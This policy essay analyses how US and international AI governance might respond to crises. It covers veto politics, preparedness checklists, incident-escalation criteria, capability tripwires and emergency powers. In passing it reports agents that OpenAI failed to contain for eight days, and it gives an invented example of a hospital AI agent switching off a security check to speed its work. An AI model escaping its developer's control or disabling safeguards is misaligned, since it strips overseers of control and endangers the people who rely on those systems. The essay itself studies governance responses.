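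Even with large majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. An override takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 House members, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation could slow America down in its race with China. But Sanders told McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump might be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day". Trump accepted new obligations for data centres when they were part of the permitting act, which he wanted, so supporters of frontier rules may do better by adding them to a larger package than by proposing a separate bill. The chip-export measures in this year's defence bill rely on the same approach.

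### Leicht's forecast of a window after the midterms

In early 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass little on AI before the midterms because Democrats could expect a better deal afterwards. Leicht expected a short window for legislation after the new Congress met, when few members would still be content to do nothing. It would close as the presidential primaries began, probably in late 2027, because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it.

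The first part has held up fairly well for legislation. Congress passed no frontier law before the election, and Democrats are now asking for more than they did in June. Leicht was also right that AI would matter to voters largely through other issues, such as prices and the environment. But he underestimated how much the executive branch would do. He expected little policy beyond deadlock and lawsuits over Trump's order on state laws, but by the end of June the government had set up voluntary testing of frontier models and suspended access to two of them.

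Nobody can test the prediction about the window until 2027. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bipartisan law, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances in the presidential race. That argument holds only if Trump cares about Vance's interests and many Republicans vote for the bill. Leicht also worried that a few defectors could block a compromise if majorities were thin. Democrats now have a large majority in the House, but they still need at least four Republicans to end debate in the Senate.

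There is also little time. January to late 2027 is less than a year, and Congress took longer than that to pass the oil-spill law after the Exxon Valdez spill. Leicht advises attaching frontier policy to issues voters already care about, since negotiators will probably drop a separate frontier proposal when it makes a deal harder to reach. For child safety, he suggests testing chatbots for deception and flattery, which are also problems in more capable models. He does not explain how to do the same for electricity, and a duty to disclose a data centre's electricity use reveals little about what the models inside it can do.

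### Incidents or grievances?

Grievances that had built up slowly probably influenced more votes in the election than the summer's incidents. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the spring, when a Gallup poll found that most Americans had concerns about having one built in their area. Few people in the August survey gave distrust of AI as their reason for opposing data centres, even though it was conducted within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. The survey was about data centres, though, so it would have missed voters who worried about escaped agents but had no opinion on construction.

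General worry about AI had also changed less than the politics. Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 per cent in June 2026, as Hickok and Rotenberg report. Pew had already recorded 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By this measure, general worry was no higher in 2026 than three years earlier, so it cannot easily explain why voters turned on data centres that year.

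Inside Congress, the incidents seem to have mattered more. The Senate talks in September were about blocking the release of unsafe models, which is unrelated to lowering electricity bills. The election may now help such proposals, even if few voters asked for them. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. People who voted for him because of data centres may also have added a vote in Congress for rules on frontier AI.

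An exit poll that asked half its respondents about AI and the other half about data centres would have been the simplest way to separate the two influences. Pollsters can still do this in 2027. A survey that had interviewed the same people in June and August would show whether the breach changed their minds.

Researchers can also compare counties, because the breach was national news while data centres are local. Suppose Democrats gained nine points in counties with a disputed project and seven points in similar counties without one. The two-point difference would be a rough estimate of the local effect. It would probably be too low, since higher power prices spread well beyond the county where a data centre stands. The other seven points would still combine the effects of the incidents, inflation, Trump and everything else that reached the whole country.

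For legislators, the best evidence would be a recorded vote on a frontier AI bill. If the new supporters came mostly from districts with data-centre disputes, the grievances probably helped persuade them. If they came evenly from all districts and had changed position between July and September, the incidents would be the better explanation.

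## How to prepare and respond

### The argument for waiting

Some people who want stronger AI rules think there is little point in pushing for them now, because a crisis will eventually create support for them. Their argument assumes that a crisis will happen, that it will happen soon enough, that people will interpret it correctly, and that the resulting law will be good.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible now. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But they call relying on a crisis "explicitly second-best", and they want governments to prepare before one happens.

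The first premise is the most likely to be true. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even highly reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. If safeguards had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 independent failures, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, a failure can only trigger a policy change if someone outside the company learns of it. Several triggers became public in 2026, and Congress still passed no law on frontier models. The argument therefore depends on a much stronger trigger than those, which is less certain to occur.

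Lack of time is a bigger problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. Officials may also misjudge how long they have, because people are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year, doubling in size about every three years.

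Opponents of early regulation reply that lawmakers often aim at the wrong technology. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to anticipate the effects of home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules before a crisis, but not to delay hiring experts or collecting incident reports.

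The third premise is that people will interpret the trigger correctly, which they have a poor record of doing. After the September 2001 attacks, some officials used them to justify invading Iraq, and the first explanation of the Hugging Face breach was wrong. People may also come to depend on an AI system before it causes an incident. If thousands of hospitals use it, officials will be tempted to accept a quick patch, because shutting it down would immediately cause obvious harm. Supporters of waiting can reply that experts can prepare people to interpret a crisis. That would help, but companies and rival governments can prepare their own interpretations.

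Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance. The best reply is that legislators at least know more after a disaster than before it, though they may still know too little if they vote before investigators report.

Claims that a policy is politically impossible also go out of date. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They probably had national laws in mind, but by December Texas had paused approvals and several American communities had banned construction. The argument for waiting is therefore a weak reason to do nothing, although it does support preparing for a crisis while pressing for policies that can pass without one.

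### What must exist before a dramatic moment

A government that must act within days will mostly use what it already has. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties and agreements in advance. Their example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, which was drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. A proposal drafted in advance can therefore help with gradual change as well as with a shock.

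In their view, such a draft needs a settled core that defines what it covers, what governments must do and how to verify compliance. It also needs separate sections that officials can choose from to suit the crisis, and it should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. A national bill could follow the same pattern. Its core could be a duty to report the incident and preserve records, which almost any AI crisis would call for, and legislators could add sections on infrastructure, children or model testing as needed.

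Gabsherm adds that a proposal should be short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation, and that congressional staff should have seen it beforehand. The federal commission whose work shaped the 2022 cyber reporting law made more than 80 recommendations, and the government carried out roughly 80 per cent of them over five years. This suggests that advocates should plan to keep working long after the first law passed in response to a crisis.

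Somebody also has to establish what caused the incident. Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, since they already test models and have agreements with developers. Governments could then investigate jointly and announce their findings together, which would make the result harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. But these bodies can only help if they still exist when a crisis comes. Gabsherm notes that the US government narrowed the mission of its institute and dissolved the cyber review board created by Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order while the board was in the middle of an investigation. A body that Congress had set up and funded by law would be harder to remove.

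Investigators also need access to the company involved. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing government auditors inside leading developers, as nuclear regulators do at power plants, and regularly interviewing employees. It also recommends a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, a new model alarms several employees, but they don't know whom in government to call.

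Governments should also settle their emergency powers in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest powers to demand data quickly and to restrict a system temporarily, subject to court review. They also want developers to build in "circuit breakers", which block specific dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut a system down. Neither would work reliably on a model that people had already downloaded and modified.

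If an incident seems to have a foreign connection, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends contacting the other government through a technical channel before accusing anyone in public. The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they still need rules on when to use it.

### The "February 2020" checklist

People with good proposals must also be able to reach decision-makers. A memo written in early 2026 for AI policy organisations urges them to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue, as COVID-19 did. The memo reports that when people who expected such a moment were asked what they would do, their answers amounted to flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

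The memo recommends that each organisation choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a list of specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year. The organisation should then work backwards from each list to find what it has neglected. For an attack on water supplies in which AI may have been involved, a checklist might look like this:

- **Now:** Agree a two-page proposal with water engineers and security specialists. Meet the staff of the relevant committees. Run a drill.
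- **First 72 hours:** Tell officials what is known about AI's role and what is not. Ask companies to preserve their records.
- **First week:** Offer the proposal to sponsors in both parties. Explain the problems with any bad proposals that are gaining support.
- **First month:** Correct early mistakes as investigators learn more. Decide who will still be working on the bill a year later.

There is little evidence yet on whether such lists work. According to the memo, some people found similar plans very helpful when responding to the Hugging Face breach, but that breach did not lead to a federal law. An organisation that declares a crisis too early can also damage its own credibility and that of others. One reader of the memo doubted that events like the breach create much opportunity for policy change, noting that even the New Deal came more than three years after the 1929 stock market crash.

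A checklist that covers only the first week suits executive action better than legislation, which usually takes many months.

The AI industry already has many of the contacts its critics need. Gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. The House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, and could give Congress another source of information. But if its members' contacts are mostly in AI companies, the caucus could spread a company's first account of an incident without checking it. The caucus would be more useful if its members agreed in advance which records to request, which independent experts to call and which committee would issue subpoenas.

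### When to involve other countries

Most AI incidents don't need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for finding the ones that do. The test has three possible results: "escalate" (governments need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is necessary).

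Suppose that hospitals in Ireland, Canada and Kenya use an American company's AI agent to maintain their software. The agent begins switching off a security check that slows its work. Criminals discover this at one Irish hospital, steal patient records and force the hospital to cancel operations for two days, but nobody dies. The test would treat this invented incident as follows:

| Criterion | Answer | Effect |
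|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, the agent's logs record the change | Continue |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? | No | Continue |
| 3. Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | No, the company can still stop the agent | No immediate escalation |
| 4. Does it share a cause with recent incidents? | Yes, two Canadian hospitals found the same change last month | Assess all three together |
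| 5. Is there a recognised type of harm, and is it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)? | There is harm, which the assessors put at Level 3 | No escalation for severity |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, hospitals in three countries must restore the check | Alert |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | No change |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a fault that affects others? | Yes, Kenyan hospitals had the same fault but were not attacked | Alert |

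The result is an alert, but small changes in the facts would alter it. If some agents kept running after the company tried to stop them, the incident would escalate at criterion 3, however little harm they had done. If patients died in two countries and the assessors raised the severity to Level 4, the incident would escalate because criterion 6 is also met.

Criterion 3 follows the public health rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that a developer may detect the theft of a model but not the harm that follows elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues therefore criticise California's SB 53 for treating the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

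The test is weaker when the cause is unclear. If the hospital's logs were missing, investigators might not know whether the agent or a technician had switched off the check, and the incident could fail at criterion 1. When Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten real incidents, they excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Confidence levels could help by letting a government send a provisional alert when AI's involvement was only probable.

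Assessors could also disagree about severity and control. Gomez and colleagues escalated two incidents involving psychological harm and sexual deepfakes, even though neither reached Level 4 in any category on their numerical scale. They also don't settle whether a developer has lost control of agents it could stop but hasn't noticed. OpenAI was in that position for eight days in July.

Tests won't help if governments hear of an incident too late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's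 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and separate guidance divides these incidents into four severity levels. Governments would need to agree on how these levels and deadlines match before they could rely on one another's reports.

### Working towards a tipping point

Gradual change requires different work, and no single event marks when to start. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, describes how quickly official interest can fade. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety".

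Whittlestone recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a government's existing goals. For example, a government that doubts the extreme risks may still want to prepare for attacks on its power grid. She insists that the shared goal be genuine. By that standard, people who want liability rules for AI agents have a natural ally in parents suing chatbot companies. Opponents of data centres are less certain allies, because a safety test would not address their local complaints.

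Coalitions can also fail because each member waits for the others. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which people had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. One remedy would be conditional pledges. If ten senators each promised to co-sponsor a bill if nine others did too, none would have to go first. The pledges would also reveal some of the hidden support that Granovetter's model describes.

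Indicators can help people notice slow changes. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for a continuing harm and treating an unusual rise as an incident, as banks do with fraud losses. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious mental-health problems. If a regulator set the limit at 0.09 per cent and the figure reached 0.10 per cent, the regulator would investigate even if no single case had made the news. This could counteract habituation, but companies hold most of the data and define such problems differently. The regulator would also have to choose the limit carefully, because people would learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms.

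Legislators can introduce rules in stages, starting with incident reports, then independent audits, then a power to block releases. The reports would provide evidence for the later stages. But politicians may pass the first stage and consider the problem solved. To reduce that risk, they could write the later stages into the original law, each with a start date or a capability threshold, so that opponents would need a new vote to stop them.

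Elections affect this schedule. If Leicht is right that the window will close in late 2027, sponsors need their texts, allies and cost estimates ready when the new Congress meets.

### How the four triggers differ

The table below applies mainly to the United States. Entries marked "E" are based on evidence from past cases, often only one or two, and entries marked "J" are judgements about what is likely or would help.

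| Trigger | Who acts first | Likely first measure | Likely mistake | Most useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that uses AI | Federal agencies with existing powers (E) | Security rules for the industry attacked (E) | Regulating victims but ignoring the model that helped the attacker (J) | A team that can establish AI's role within days (J) |
| Misaligned behaviour | The developer, then state attorneys general (E) | Company pauses and demands for records (E) | Writing a law before anyone knows the cause, or exempting the tests in which incidents happen (J) | Independent investigators with access to staff, models and records (J) |
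| Harm to children | Families, regulators and companies (E) | Lawsuits, inquiries and new limits on products (E) | Age checks that expose adults' private lives, or bans too broad to survive in court (J) | Narrow draft laws that privacy and free-speech lawyers have tested (J) |
| Foreign capability jump | The president and trade or security agencies (J) | Bans on government devices and tighter chip controls (E) | Racing to close a gap that doesn't exist (E for missiles in 1957, J for AI) | A trusted public estimate of the gap (J) |

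The first row applies to attacks that cause visible disruption. The evidence in the last row is mixed because other disputes with China also contributed to the chip controls.

Independent investigation would probably help most across the four kinds of event. Investigators would establish whether AI contributed to a cyberattack and why an agent misbehaved, and their findings would help a court judge a chatbot's part in a death. Similar expertise would help governments compare foreign models with their own. If a country can fund only one new institution before the next crisis, it should probably choose an independent investigative body.

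### The PATRIOT Act and expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act shows why having a proposal ready is not enough. The House passed the final bill by 357 votes to 66 one day after its introduction, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 the next day. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. Congress could move this fast because it had existing surveillance proposals to draw on, but members had little time to consider how agencies might use the new powers.

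As a safeguard, Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. In March 2006, after a short extension, it made 14 of the 16 permanent. Section 215, which let the government demand business records, was one of the two that kept an expiry date. The government used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, but the public did not learn this until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

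The expiry date then made Section 215 easier to change. The section lapsed briefly in June 2015, and its supporters needed votes to restore it. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records as part of the renewal, and let the section lapse again in March 2020.

An expiry date gives critics of a power leverage, because its supporters must win another vote to keep it. But agencies get used to their powers, and few politicians want to be blamed for an attack that follows a lapse. Legislators also can't review a power properly if they don't know how officials have used it.

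Congress could set expiry dates for emergency powers over AI but make the duty to report incidents permanent. For example, a law could let a federal department order a developer to shut down a model, with that power ending after two years unless Congress renewed it. An independent body could publish an account of every use of the power six months before the vote. If the reporting duty ended on the same date, lawmakers would lose the evidence they needed to decide. Expiry dates can also end good laws, particularly if companies delay complying because they expect the laws to expire.

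### Commitments triggered by capabilities

Governments and companies can also act on what a model is able to do, before anyone has used it to cause harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with the developer delaying the model if necessary. He calls X a tripwire and suggests six:

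- helping a non-expert make and release a highly destructive chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state with moderate resources make far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more effective for its cost;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws;
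- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself.

A good tripwire should involve a credible threat that might emerge fairly soon and is hard to guard against. Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost. For example, if they cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, they would be worth adopting at a total cost of up to $1 billion, including the cost of any delay to useful products.

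The tests must become harder as models improve. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous chemistry is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. In one, an amateur would follow the model's instructions to complete a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon.

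Claude Mythos Preview arguably crossed the tripwire for software flaws in April 2026, sixteen months after Karnofsky wrote about it, and Anthropic restricted the model's release. The capability test in Executive Order 14409 is a weaker tripwire because the review it triggers is voluntary.

The main advantage of tripwires over reacting to events is that nobody has to be harmed first or prove afterwards that AI was responsible. But a tripwire only covers dangers that someone has thought to measure, and measuring a danger doesn't ensure that anyone controls it. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability before the Hugging Face breach, yet OpenAI still failed to contain its agents. Companies can also weaken their own commitments. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without those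 safeguards.

Mengesha proposes a public registry to make such plans more credible and to cover what happens when prevention fails. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file standard plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would specify what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could then find out before a crisis if, for instance, a hospital network and an AI company each expected the other to disconnect a faulty agent. Organisations that did not act when their triggers occurred could forfeit a bond. Companies have reason to resist, since vague plans leave them more freedom. Some details would also have to be kept secret from attackers.

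### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", under which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend very large sums on experts, testing, information and flexible legal powers, so that they could regulate competently if the need became clear. This would prepare them for more possibilities, including ones that no tripwire anticipates.

The case depends on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that its military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build. If these hold, Winter and Bullock argue, a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. They add that people who want much stricter laws should support the proposal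 too, because they could still campaign for more.

The argument about cost would justify almost any programme, because almost any programme has some small chance of helping. Governments can't hire the same scarce expert for all of them, so they would still have to compare programmes and choose. Companies also probably wouldn't consider the burden negligible, since some objected even to voluntary reviews in May 2026.

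The more basic disagreement is about timing. Radical optionality depends on governments recognising the danger and using their new powers in time. They may not manage this if the decisive advance happens within months, inside a company, while legislators are still debating what they have learned. Capability tripwires could reduce that risk by settling some decisions beforehand. They depend on the testers and reliable information that radical optionality would pay for, so the two approaches combine better with each other than with simply waiting for an event.

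### The ethical limit

Most writers on preparing for a crisis reject the idea of causing one, though people who prepare may be tempted to want it. Wilkinson and colleagues state that crises are not desirable, and a similar guide for advocates says its advice is not a call to induce a warning shot. A disaster harms people who have not agreed to suffer for the sake of legal reform, and it may lead to worse laws.

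The same limit applies to exaggeration, which is dishonest and makes the next warning harder to believe. Researchers may demonstrate a dangerous capability in a secure simulation if they explain what they staged, but they should not release a dangerous agent to make the point or describe a simulated attack as a real one. Lobbyists may present an existing bill as an answer to a new event, but they should be able to explain which part of the harm it would have prevented.

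Preparing for a crisis can also tempt advocates to oppose a modest improvement because it might make the crisis, and the stronger law they hope would follow, less likely. Blocking a useful safeguard for this reason risks other people's safety, even if the advocates do nothing to cause an incident.
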